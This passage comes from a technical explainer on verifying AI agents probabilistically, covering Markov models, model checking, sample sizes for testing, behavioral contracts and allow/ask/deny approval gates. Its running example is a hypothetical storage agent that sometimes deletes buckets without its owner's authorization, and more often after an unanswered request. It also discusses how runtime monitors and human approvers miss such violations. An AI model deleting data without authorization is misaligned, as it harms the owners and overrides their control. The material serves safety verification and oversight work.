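One can also solve the chain by counting visits, a method that *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies to the reliability of agents. A matrix inverse gives the average number of visits to each state, here 1.073 to *working* and 0.730 to *asking*. Multiplying each number by the risk per visit splits the total probability of a violation into 0.0215 from deletions without asking (1.073 × 0.02) and 0.0131 from faulty approvals (0.730 × 0.018). Even with perfect approvals, the agent would satisfy the authorization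 rule with probability 0.979, below a 0.98 requirement. If the agent always finished instead of deleting without asking, the probability would be 0.987.

Limiting the number of steps can change whether a requirement is met. An unapproved deletion can happen at the first step or, after an unanswered request, at the third. Over two steps, the first-approval rule therefore holds with probability exactly 0.98, which meets a requirement of at least 0.98. Over the whole run, the probability is lower and the rule fails the requirement. When there is a step limit, the model checker repeatedly multiplies by the transition probabilities instead of solving equations. Because the two-step probability equals the bound, even a tiny numerical error could reverse the result.

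### The cost of checking LTL and PCTL

Checking a PCTL formula requires no automaton, because each temporal operator has its own P. The model checker starts with the innermost P, calculates its probability in every state, and labels the states where the bound holds. It treats that label as an ordinary proposition when it evaluates the next P. With the nested formula that limits the risk of each step to 1%, the state *working* does not get the label, so the formula fails at the start of the run. The number of arithmetic operations in Hansson and Jonsson's 1994 algorithm is polynomial in the sizes of the chain and the formula.

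Checking an LTL formula can take much more computation, because the automaton may have to track many combinations of events. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that checking a Markov chain takes time polynomial in the size of the chain but exponential in the length of the formula. For a Markov decision process, the worst case is doubly exponential in the formula's length. These growth rates matter little for a single approval rule, because its automaton has three states.

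Having many buckets is a bigger problem. If each of 20 buckets has its own approval bit, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations, and each can occur with many agent states. Checking one bucket at a time and adding up the risks takes less computation. If the probability of a violation is at most 0.001 for each bucket, it is at most 0.02 for the whole run, even if the violations are not independent.

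PRISM and Storm are two widely used probabilistic model checkers. PRISM also has its own modeling language, which Storm can read. In this language, a model is a list of commands that each have a condition and some weighted outcomes. The command for *working* would be:

`[] s=working -> 0.02:(s'=deleting) + 0.68:(s'=asking) + 0.30:(s'=finished);`

Strict PCTL allows only yes-or-no questions, but both tools also accept the query P=?, which returns the probability itself. The probability is more useful to an operator who has not yet chosen a threshold. To save memory, a tool can build only the states that a run can reach. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* describes one such tool, COOL-MC, which queries a trained policy for its action in each reachable state and adds only the states that can follow from that action.

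### Choices with no known probability

Some things that affect an agent have no stable frequency. For example, suppose that users sometimes tell the storage agent to hurry, and nobody can say how often. When told to hurry, it deletes without asking with probability 0.05, asks with probability 0.55 and finishes with probability 0.40. A Markov decision process can include both these probabilities and the ones for normal operation, without assigning a probability to which set applies.

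A strategy is a way of making all the open choices. The agent meets a run requirement only if the rule holds with at least the required probability under every strategy, so the model checker looks for the worst one. The equation for the first-approval rule becomes

x = max(0.02 + 0.068x, 0.05 + 0.055x).

Starting from x = 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly gives 0.05, then 0.0528, then 0.0529, where the value settles. In the worst case, the agent is always in a hurry and the rule holds with probability 0.947. This model therefore fails the 0.95 requirement that the original chain passed. The same method works for models with many choices, without listing every strategy.

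The result depends on which choices the modeler leaves open. If the agent is free to make any tool call, the worst-case probability of an unapproved deletion is 1, because the agent could delete immediately. If a gate blocks every deletion without an approval signal, the agent can only ask or finish until it receives one. The worst strategy is then to keep asking until approval arrives, which gives a 2% probability of an unauthorized deletion. The authorization rule therefore holds with probability at least 0.98 regardless of the agent's habits, assuming that the agent's messages cannot change the 2%.

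A worst-case calculation can also be far too pessimistic if it lets the agent's choices depend on facts the agent cannot observe. Suppose the agent may ask again after receiving an approval signal, and each new approval again has a 2% chance of being faulty. In the model, the agent could keep asking until a faulty approval arrives and only then delete, which makes an unauthorized deletion certain. An agent that cannot tell faulty approvals from sound ones could not follow this strategy, and its worst-case probability of an unauthorized deletion is still 2%. Restricting strategies to what the agent can observe turns the model into a partially observable Markov decision process. No algorithm can solve the worst-case problem for all such models when runs have no length limit.

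### Probabilities known only within intervals

An operator may instead know that each probability lies within some range. Suppose the agent deletes without asking with probability 0.01 to 0.04, asks with probability 0.60 to 0.75, and otherwise finishes. A request leads to approval with probability 0.85 to 0.95. In an interval Markov chain, the model checker picks the values in each range that make a violation most or least likely, subject to the probabilities from each state adding up to 1. Here the extremes are

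highest: x = 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.15x, so x = 0.0451

lowest: x = 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.05x, so x = 0.0103.

The first-approval rule therefore holds with probability between 0.955 and 0.9897. The agent definitely passes at a threshold of 0.95 and definitely fails at 0.99. At 0.98, the intervals do not determine whether it passes, so the operator needs more data or a different threshold.

Intervals from a modest number of runs can be too wide to be useful. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports a transition in simulated traces with an estimated probability of 0.034 and a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.092. If the storage agent's probability of deleting without asking had that interval, and the other numbers in the hand-solved chain stayed the same, the rule would hold with a probability between 0.90 and 0.996.

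Giving each probability its own interval also doesn't show how often errors occur together. Suppose an action must pass both a user's click, which lets through 86.4% of bad actions, and a classifier, which lets through 17%. If their errors are independent, 14.7% of bad actions pass both. Without that assumption, the share could be anything from 3.4% to 17%, and at 17% the click adds no protection. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents' security policies whose conditions are uncertain, for example because a detector of personal data sometimes fails. Its method computes an upper bound on the probability of a policy violation, and the bound is valid for any correlation between the conditions. The paper reports that the method improved the trade-off between security and usefulness on benchmarks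 for terminal and tool-calling agents. The policies are written in Datalog, a rule language for databases, rather than temporal logic.

### Checking a language model's output token by token

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies the method to text generation. Its tool, LLMChecker, treats every possible text as a state and every next token (a word or part of a word) as a transition, whose probability is the one the model assigns to that token. Since a model has thousands of possible tokens at each step, the tool keeps only the most likely ones, until their combined probability reaches a chosen share or their number reaches a maximum. All the others lead to a single end state. Storm then checks the resulting chain.

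In one test, Mistral-7B continued the phrase "The player won because" by five tokens. At each step, the tool kept enough tokens to cover 80% of the probability, up to a limit of 15. The chain for one query had 260,351 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. The probability that the continuation would lean toward male terms was 0.0365, compared with 0.0030 for female terms.

The results that Gross and colleagues describe as exact are exact for the shortened process but only lower bounds for the model itself. If the tool keeps 80% of the probability at each of five steps, the texts it examines cover only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the total. In a smaller test with two tokens, increasing the limit from nine tokens per step to 32,000 raised the result from 0.004 to 0.005. An approval rule needs an upper bound on violations, so the end state for discarded tokens would have to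 count as a violation. In the five-step example, that would put the upper bound at 67% or more, which is too high to be useful.

A single tool call can take dozens of tokens, so this approach would not even reach the agent's second action. Models of agents therefore use whole actions as steps. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a known Markov decision process and lets a language model make the choices. Fixing the model's choice in each state leaves a Markov chain, which Storm can check. "Memoryless" means that the choice depends only on the current state, which isn't true of most deployed agents.

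### AgentGuard and learned decision processes

Nobody has a deployed agent's decision process in advance, so *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds one while the agent works. The software records the agent's tool calls, translates them into transitions between developer-defined states, and updates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies. At regular intervals, it converts the model to PRISM's language and uses Storm to check the developer's properties. It can trigger an alert if a result crosses a threshold.

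Koohestani applied AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a program that uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. The properties included the probability of a successful fix and the expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. A high expected number could indicate a loop. The implementation is a proof of concept, and the paper gives no figures on how accurate AgentGuard's probabilities or alerts are.

AgentGuard's decision process leaves the agent's tool calls as open choices and assigns probabilities to what happens after each call. This works well for checking whether a task is achievable but poorly for checking approval rules. If the agent has a delete tool and no gate, the worst-case probability of an unapproved deletion is 1 and the best-case probability is 0, as in the example above. Neither number measures how often this agent fails to ask for approval. Calculating that requires adding the frequencies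 of the agent's choices to the model, which makes it a Markov chain.

*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor system, suggests warning the operator when the minimum probability of failure exceeds a threshold. The minimum assumes the best possible tool choices, so an agent that often chooses badly might never trigger the warning. Using the maximum would be more cautious. TriCEGAR also assigns zero probability to transitions it has never observed, so if its log contains no unapproved deletion, one is impossible in its model.

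### Does an agent have the Markov property?

When an agent's next step depends on its whole history, the usual solution is to include that history in the state. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) makes this explicit in its definition of an agent. The software around the language model builds a prompt from its current state, receives a response, and computes the next state from that state and the response. If "state" means everything the software stores, the next state depends on the past only through the current one, so the agent has the Markov property by definition.

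This reply is correct, but model checking also needs a manageable number of states. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent with a fixed memory limit corresponds to a finite Markov chain or Markov decision process. One of the paper's examples is a flight-booking agent, and a model checker could bound the probability that this agent books without the user's confirmation. If an agent can write and reread files without limit, no algorithm can answer such questions in general, although one can still check runs up to a fixed length.

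Even a fixed limit allows an enormous number of states, so in practice the modeler has to merge many of them. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* merges two situations if the same moves are possible in both. This is enough to determine which runs can occur, but to get the probabilities right, the moves must also be equally likely in both situations, which is much harder to establish for a language model.

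Keeping only the most recent actions is a simple compromise, but the number of states still grows quickly with the number of actions remembered. With 25 kinds of action, a model that remembers the last action has about 25 states. One that remembers the last two has 625, and one that remembers the last five has almost 10 million.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, measured how much the longer history helps. They tested how well different models predict an agent's next action, using cross-entropy, for which lower is better. The averages over five sets of agent runs were:

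| Information used for the prediction | Cross-entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Overall frequency of each action | 2.44 |
| Last action only | 0.93 |
| Last action and a longer stretch of history | 0.73 |
| State of an automaton with 382 to 59,510 states | 3.40 |

The last action therefore provides most of the available information. An uncertainty of 0.93 bits is like choosing among 1.9 equally likely actions, and 0.73 bits is like choosing among 1.7. The very large automata did worse than a model that ignores history, because most of their states occurred too rarely in the data to give reliable probabilities.

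A rare change in behavior hardly affects these averages, so they are reassuring about ordinary steps but not about approval. Suppose that the storage agent has the same probabilities as in the hand-solved chain until a request goes unanswered. It then deletes without asking with probability 0.25, asks again with probability 0.45 and finishes with probability 0.30. The true probability of an unapproved deletion is now 3.8%.

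A chain with a single *working* state, fitted to many runs of this agent, would also give 3.8%, even though it ignores the agent's impatience. Such a chain reproduces the average number of visits to each state, and therefore how often runs end in each outcome, as long as approved and unapproved deletions are separate outcomes. The operator could have obtained the same number by counting violations in those runs.

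The single-state chain's missing memory can make its predictions wrong when conditions change. If owners start to leave half of all requests unanswered instead of a tenth, the chain predicts unapproved deletions in 5.3% of runs, but the true figure is 13.0%. Partway through a run, just after an unanswered request, the chain still gives a 3.8% probability of an unapproved deletion, when the true probability is 26%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes using fitted chains to predict the effect of local changes, such as giving an agent a fallback tool, and these predictions can have the same error.

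*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests for missing memory by comparing a chain that uses only the current state with one that uses the last two, penalizing the larger chain for its extra parameters. On 15 simulated data sets with two-step memory, this test rejected the simpler chain every time. A second test, which only compared how long successful runs took, never rejected it. The paper leaves analysis of raw traces from standard agent benchmarks to future work. A two-step test also may not detect a change that depends on, say, three ignored messages.

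Other methods add states only where the agent's behavior requires them. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group similar actions and observations, then learns a Markov chain whose states reflect differences in what the agent does next. TriCEGAR splits states by stored variables, such as whether the agent has written any files, and chooses the variables that best predict the next tool call. In a test on simulated file operations, it detected unusual runs but also raised many false alarms about the ratio of reads to writes. Koohestani and colleagues take the false alarms as a sign that some states still merge different patterns, and they have not yet implemented the step that would split those states further.

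For the impatient storage agent, adding one state, *working after an unanswered request*, would correct all of the errors above. But in 1,000 runs the agent would visit this state only about 71 times and make about 18 unapproved deletions while in it, so the estimate for its most dangerous behavior would be based on very little data.

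## Estimating the probability from observed runs

An operator who can run the agent many times can estimate the probability without a model of the agent's behavior. In statistical model checking, the operator checks each run against the formula and estimates the probability from the share of runs that satisfy it. If the storage agent breaks the first-approval rule in 20 of 1,000 test runs, the estimated probability that it obeys the rule is 98%. The method works even if the agent's next step depends on its whole history, because each complete run counts as a single observation.

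*Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) distinguishes between deciding whether the probability reaches a threshold and estimating the probability itself. A hypothesis test can decide whether it reaches the threshold, usually with fewer runs than estimation needs.

Each run has to show whether the formula is true. A finished run always shows whether deletions followed approval signals. But if an agent never stops, no finite record can show whether "the agent will always eventually send another report" is true. Esparza, Kiefer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Online Monitoring ω-Regular Properties in Unknown Markov Chains* that a monitor with no knowledge of the system can only keep answering "unknown" for such a formula, because what follows any finite record could make it true or false. For agents that run permanently, testers can use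 rules that cover only a set number of steps.

### Required probability and statistical confidence

A test report might state that "with 95% confidence, at least 99% of runs obey the rule". The 99% is the required probability that a run of the agent obeys the rule. The 95% is the statistical confidence of the test procedure, meaning that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct. This confidence is neither the probability a gate assigns to a deletion being authorized nor the probability that this particular agent meets the requirement, which would also depend on what one assumed about the agent before testing.

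Hoeffding's bound gives a number of runs that is sufficient whatever the true probability is. To be within ε of it with confidence 1 − α, a tester needs

n ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For a margin of 0.01 at 95% confidence, this is 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to 26,492, while reducing the margin to 0.001 increases it to about 1.84 million. Extra confidence is cheap compared with extra precision.

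Hoeffding's bound requires more runs than necessary when an agent rarely breaks the rule, because it doesn't account for how much less the results vary when violations are rare. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) also describes the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose width depends on the observed number of violations and which still guarantees its stated confidence. With 20 violations in 1,000 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of obeying the rule is 96.9% to 98.8%, compared with 93.7% to 100% from Hoeffding's bound. At this violation rate, slightly more than 1,100 runs would bring both ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval within one percentage point of the estimate. If half the runs broke the rule, it would take about 9,700.

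### How many clean runs are enough

If the true violation rate of an approval rule were q or higher, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs would be at most (1 − q)ⁿ. Once that chance falls to 5%, a tester who has seen no violations can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below q.

| Violation rate to rule out | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Clean runs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
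| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The test needs far fewer than 18,445 runs because it only checks whether the violation rate is below a limit, rather than estimating the rate. It also rejects many good agents. An agent that breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs, a tenth of a 1% limit, completes 299 runs without a violation only 74% of the time. A test that allows one violation needs 473 runs.

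The tester must choose between these tests in advance. Suppose a team starts a new series of 299 runs whenever it sees a violation. An agent with a violation rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing any one series, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

Sequential tests let the tester check the results after every run. Abraham Wald published the standard one, the sequential probability ratio test, in 1945, and Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons applied it to probabilistic model checking in 2002. The tester picks an acceptable violation rate and an unacceptable one, such as 0.5% and 1.5% if the limit is 1%. After each run, she updates a ratio that compares how likely the results are under the two rates. A violation multiplies the ratio by 0.015/0.005 = 3, and a clean run multiplies it by 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99. She rejects the agent if the ratio reaches 19 and accepts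 it if the ratio falls to 1/19, which keeps both error rates to about 5%.

With no violations, this test accepts the agent after 292 runs, and each violation adds about 109 runs. It rejects the agent if three violations occur in the first 37 runs. A test with the same error rates and a fixed number of runs would need slightly more than 1,000. The sequential test needs about 600 runs on average if the true rate is 0.5% and about 500 if it is 1.5%. If the true rate lies between the two, the test may accept or reject the agent, and the 5% error limits do not apply.

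*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) notes that Wald's guarantee depends on a stopping rule that the tester fixes in advance. Newer tests, which work like a series of bets, remain valid whenever the tester stops. In one such test, the tester starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.998/0.99 after each clean run and by 0.002/0.01 = 0.2 after each violation. If every run had at least a 1% chance of a violation, the score would not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reached 20 would be at most 5%. An agent with no violations reaches 20 after 373 runs, 74 more than the fixed test requires.

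This test does not require independent runs, because the 1% chance in the hypothesis is the chance given everything that happened in earlier runs. If one run does affect the next, however, the conclusion is weaker, since a score of 20 is evidence only that the chance of a violation was below 1% in some of the runs.

### Errors in labeling the runs

These calculations assume that the tester knows which runs broke the rule. A program can apply a temporal formula to a log without error. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describes ContrAgent, which uses the same contracts to block an agent's calls and to grade its recorded runs deterministically. But the authorization rule depends on a fact that the log may not contain, and a wrong value for *authorized* can give a run the wrong grade.

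The storage agent from the previous section makes an unauthorized deletion in 3.46% of runs, including 1.31% in which the deletion follows an approval signal that did not amount to authorization. A checker that treats every approval signal as authorization misses the deletions in that 1.31%, so its estimate of the probability that a run has no unauthorized deletion approaches 97.9% instead of the true 96.5%. More runs do not correct this error. With 18,445 runs and an estimate of 97.9%, Hoeffding's bound would give an interval of 96.9% to 98.9%, which excludes the true probability.

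False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If a checker catches every violation but also flags 1% of clean runs, an agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% appears to have a rate of 1.1%. Its chance of passing the 299-run test falls from 74% to about 4%.

A tester can correct for both errors if their rates are known:

true rate = (flagged share − f) / (s − f),

where s is the share of violating runs that the checker flags and f is the share of clean runs that it flags. Suppose it flags 2% of all runs and s is 80%. If f is 0.5%, the true rate is 1.9%. If f is 1%, the true rate is 1.3%, and if f is 2%, every flag could be a false alarm. Distinguishing these cases takes a hand-checked sample with many hundreds of clean runs, and the people who check it need better evidence than the log, such as the owners' own answers.

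Staged tests avoid most of this problem. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) lists the caller's authority among the preconditions of an agent's contract, and a tester who writes the scenario can set that authority before the run starts. The label is then correct by construction, but only for scenarios that someone thought to write, and real owners give ambiguous answers that a script may not include.

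### Learning a Markov chain from the runs

An operator can use the runs to estimate a Markov chain and have a model checker calculate the probability, as ProbGuard does, instead of counting violations. The simplest estimate of each transition's probability is the number of times the agent made that transition divided by the number of times it left the state where the transition starts.

Using the chain does not reduce the number of runs needed to answer a single question about whether runs reach a violation, because it gives the same result as counting, as it did for the impatient storage agent.

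A Markov chain can reduce the number of test runs needed when testers can start the agent in a rare situation. Suppose the agent can break the withdrawal rule only after an owner revokes an approval, and long-term records show that 1% of runs contain a revocation, never more than one. The tester stages a revocation at the start of each test. After 299 clean tests, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent breaks the rule after fewer than 1% of revocations, and therefore in fewer than 0.01% of runs. If she tested complete runs instead, she would need 29,956 clean runs in a row to establish the same limit with the same confidence. The shorter method relies on the Markov condition, because the agent must behave after a staged revocation as it would after a real one halfway through a long task.

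Like TriCEGAR, the simple estimate gives unseen transitions a probability of zero. Laplace smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to the count of every transition that could occur:

estimate = (count + α) / (visits + α × number of possible transitions).

Suppose the agent was in a state 40 times and never performed a deletion from it. With three possible transitions and α = 1, the estimated probability of deletion is 1/43, or 2.3%. With α = 0.1, it is 0.25%. The choice of α therefore largely determines the estimate for the event the operator is worried about. Smoothing also requires a list of possible transitions, which the data alone cannot provide.

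Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can also cause large errors in the calculated result. For example, suppose an agent waits for an owner who, at each step, approves with probability 0.001 and refuses with probability 0.001. She eventually approves with probability 0.5. If the estimates are 0.0005 for approval and 0.0015 for refusal, each is off by only 0.0005, but the calculated probability of eventual approval is 0.25.

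There is a general bound on this growth for chains with the same possible transitions. Call a state undecided if it can still lead to the event in question but is not itself that event. Let η be the largest total error in the outgoing probabilities of any one state, and let c be the lowest probability, from any undecided state, of leaving the undecided states within ℓ steps. The error in the final probability is then less than

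ℓ × η / c.

In the waiting example, η is 0.001 and c is 0.002 for a single step, so the bound is 0.5, twice the actual error. The storage agent solved by hand leaves the undecided states with probability at least 0.32 at each step, so an η of 0.01 gives a bound of 3.1 percentage points. The actual error is at most about half a percentage point, so the bound is safe but can be very loose. Errors grow most when an agent spends a long time in undecided states.

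No procedure can learn a chain from a finite number of runs and guarantee a chosen accuracy for all LTL formulas at once. Such a guarantee is possible for path formulas built from ordinary computation tree logic, which has no probability bounds, if one knows which transitions can occur. PCTL formulas are a problem because a small error in a probability close to its bound can change a formula from true to false.

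If an agent runs permanently, the operator may have one long record instead of many runs. *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains* (Wolfer and Kontorovich, 2019) shows that how long the record must be to learn the agent's Markov chain depends on how rarely the agent visits its rarest state and how quickly the starting state stops affecting later ones. For an agent that handles a revocation twice a year, the operator would need a record of many years.

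### Related runs and changing conditions

Most of the sample sizes above assume that runs are independent and drawn from the conditions the agent will face in use. But a test of 1,000 runs might consist of 20 tasks attempted 50 times each. In the extreme case where the task alone determines whether the agent breaks the rule, the effective sample size is 20, and even 1,000 clean runs show only that fewer than about 14% of tasks lead to a violation. Memory files carried between runs also create dependence. Drawing a new task at random for each run and clearing the memory removes both problems, but the result then describes an agent without memory.

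Changes in the mix of tasks can matter even more. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 0.1% of tasks with staging buckets and 5% with payroll buckets. If 1% of test tasks involve payroll, the overall violation rate is about 0.15%. If a new department joins and raises the share of payroll tasks to 20%, the overall rate rises to 1.08%, although the agent has not changed. A tester who records results by type of task can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix. But 1,000 test runs would have included only about ten payroll tasks, so the recalculated rate would be very uncertain.

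Recalculation does not work after an update to the underlying model, because the rate for each type of task may have changed. The old runs are at best a reason to expect similar behavior, so the 299 or 2,995 clean runs have to come from the new version.

### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes a format for probabilistic requirements on agents. A contract contains preconditions, hard rules that the agent must never break, soft rules that it may break briefly, and recovery actions. An agent "(p, δ, k)-satisfies" the contract over a session of T steps if two conditions hold whenever the preconditions do:

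- With probability at least p, the agent obeys every hard rule at every step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules that the agent obeys drops below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

The first condition is a run requirement with a step limit. Bhardwaj presents both conditions as PCTL formulas, but the second has "eventually" inside "always" with only one P operator, so it would usually be called an LTL formula with a probability bound.

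In this definition, δ is a tolerance for broken soft rules. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes it as setting a confidence of 1 − δ. The definition contains no statistical confidence, so a tester who wants to show that an agent satisfies a contract has to choose one separately.

An approval rule for deletions belongs among the hard rules, because no recovery action restores a permanently deleted bucket. Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each of 100 steps with probability 0.99, and so complies throughout only about 37% of the time. If recovery succeeds after 95% of violations, the probability that the agent recovers from every violation is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The second figure is higher because it includes runs in which the agent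 broke the rule and then recovered, but recovery does not make violations less frequent.

Bhardwaj tested the framework on seven models in 1,980 sessions and reports that agents with contracts complied with 88% to 100% of hard constraints. He suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses. An even split would give each model about 283 sessions, which is slightly too few to establish that level at 95% confidence even if no session had a violation.

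For agents that run in sequence, the framework multiplies the success probabilities of the agents and the handoffs between them. Five agents at 0.95 and four handoffs at 0.98 give 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.71. This assumes that, given valid input, an agent's success does not depend on what happened inside the previous agent. Bhardwaj and two colleagues later tested this assumption on 18,000 tasks that one agent handed to another, scored by fixed rules rather than by a model. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the association between their failures, but using one from a different vendor did not reduce it significantly further.

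Shared failures are dangerous when one agent is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If two checkers each miss 10% of unauthorized deletions and their misses overlap as much as in this experiment, 9.5% get past both, compared with 1% if the misses were independent. But the overlap helps when a task requires both agents to succeed. If each fails 10% of the time, both succeed 89.5% of the time, compared with 81% if their failures were independent.

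### Combining separately tested layers

Bensalem and colleagues propose three layers of checks, each with its own probabilistic contract. The first checks the plan against the user's intent, permissions and policy. The second checks whether the system may act under current conditions, and the third monitors execution. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption. For the storage agent, the layers might check that the owner authorized the deletion, that the bucket still contains what she approved, and that the call deletes nothing else.

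If the layers' guarantees hold with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then all three hold with probability at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three layers' guarantees each hold with probability 0.9, all three therefore hold together with probability at least 0.7, however their failures are related. The probability is 0.9³ = 0.729 if the failures are independent and 0.9 if they coincide completely. Bensalem and colleagues' example uses 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, which gives at least 0.770 without assuming independence and 0.787 with it. An exact answer requires conditional probabilities, such as how often the second layer's guarantee holds when the first one's does. With assumed values of 0.94 and 0.96 for these, their example gives 0.857.

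The general formula can become useless as the number of layers grows. For four layers that each succeed with probability 0.75, it gives a lower bound of zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on it by measuring how often components succeed together and finding the lowest overall success probability consistent with those measurements. On data from a four-stage system, measuring fourteen quantities instead of ten raised the guaranteed probability from 0.25 to 0.41. They also prove that fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can be worse than using no model, because if the model is wrong, more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

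Testing layers separately also takes more runs than testing the whole system. Without assuming independence, three equally reliable layers guarantee 99% overall only if each fails in at most 0.33% of cases. Establishing this for all three with 95% confidence takes 1,227 clean tests per layer, while 299 clean runs of the complete system would establish 99% overall with the same confidence. Separate tests are worthwhile mainly if the operator can replace one layer and keep the results for the other two. Bensalem and colleagues note that if the underlying language model changes, all the probabilities have to be estimated again from new runs.

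They also acknowledge that estimating these probabilities from dependent data is an unsolved problem. Part of their reasoning is too pessimistic for whole-run tests. They note that each step depends on earlier context and that the same instruction can produce different plans, but neither fact makes separate runs dependent if every run starts fresh with a randomly chosen task. The problem does arise for estimates that treat steps within a run as separate observations, and for logs from an agent whose memory and users carry over between tasks. Tests that are valid at any stopping time can handle such dependence, but they give wider intervals. Nobody has yet extended them to several different layers in runs of varying length.

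## Setting the threshold by what is at stake

The thresholds in the examples so far, such as 0.95 and 0.99, were arbitrary. An operator can instead derive one from the value of a correct decision and the cost of a wrong one. Suppose an authorized deletion is worth 1, an unauthorized one costs 99, and a denial is worth 0. If the gate's belief in authorization is q, allowing the deletion is worth, on average,

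q × 1 − (1 − q) × 99.

This is 0 when q is 0.99 and negative below that, so the gate should allow the deletion only if q is at least 0.99.

In general, if an authorized deletion is worth B and an unauthorized one costs H, the threshold is

H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B. It is 0.9 if the harm is 9 times the benefit and 0.999 if the harm is 999 times the benefit. If denying an authorized deletion causes a further loss, such as a missed deadline, that loss adds to B and lowers the threshold.

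Irreversibility raises the threshold by increasing H. Suppose the permanent loss of a bucket costs 999, while restoring it from a backup costs 4. Without a backup, the threshold is 0.999. With a backup that works 99% of the time, the average harm is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 999 = 13.95, and the threshold falls to 13.95/14.95, or about 0.933. A belief requirement can therefore set a different threshold for each kind of bucket:

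G((delete ∧ payroll) → belief(authorized) ≥ 0.999) ∧ G((delete ∧ staging) → belief(authorized) ≥ 0.933).

### Allow, ask or deny

The gate can also ask the owner. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.05 and she always answers correctly. The deletion then goes ahead exactly when it is authorized, so asking is worth q − 0.05. Asking is better than denying when q is above 0.05. It is better than allowing when the average harm it prevents, 99 × (1 − q), is more than 0.05, which holds for q below about 0.9995. If the owner is always right, asking is therefore the best choice for almost every value of q.

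For an approver who makes mistakes, let b be the probability that she passes an unauthorized deletion and g the probability that she passes an authorized one, and let c be the cost of the question. Asking is then worth

g × q × B − b × (1 − q) × H − c.

It is better than denying if

q > (bH + c) / (bH + gB),

and better than allowing if

q < ((1 − b)H − c) / ((1 − b)H + (1 − g)B).

If the approver passes every authorized deletion but stops only 13.6% of unauthorized ones, asking is best only for beliefs between about 0.989 and 0.996. The 13.6% is an illustrative figure from Anthropic's experiment, in which testers blocked that share of clearly dangerous commands. The table adds error rates from two other studies of human approvers. None of the three studies measured unauthorized deletions.

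| Approver | Ask above | Ask below |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.05 | 0.9995 |
| Prompt that spells out the combined effect (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.967 | 0.997 |
| Approval of every action (Yan) | 0.978 | 0.998 |
| Conventional prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| Stops 13.6%, passes all authorized deletions | 0.989 | 0.996 |

The lower limit changes most. At a belief of 0.90, approval from the last of these approvers would raise the belief only to 0.912. The gate would have to deny the deletion whatever she answered, so asking her would be pointless. Stronger confirmation, such as a signed message that names the bucket, could make asking worthwhile again.

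*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a gate that decides whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking about a clear instruction or 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, the gate executes when the estimated probability that the instruction is clear is above 18/19 (about 95%), refuses when it is below 40%, and asks in between.

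Derner points out that raising the cost of unsafe execution makes this gate ask more often but not refuse more often. This is true only because the cost of asking about an unsafe instruction stays at 2, which corresponds to the person mistakenly confirming one in 20 unsafe instructions and the robot then executing them. If the cost of unsafe execution rose from 20 to 100 at the same error rate, asking about an unsafe instruction would cost 6, and the gate should refuse at any belief below 67%. So when the approver is fallible, higher stakes call for more refusals as well as more questions.

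Derner tested the gate on written instructions, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household tasks its average loss was 0.28, compared with 0.57 for a prompt that listed the costs and asked the model to choose. But the gate executed only 72% of the clear household instructions, and it needed eleven model outputs per decision instead of one. In two new robot settings and on an outside benchmark, it was significantly better than the cost prompt in only two of six configurations each.

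### The effect of asking more often

The calculation for the storage agent treats the approver's error rate as fixed, but asking more questions may make each answer less informative. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% late in one.

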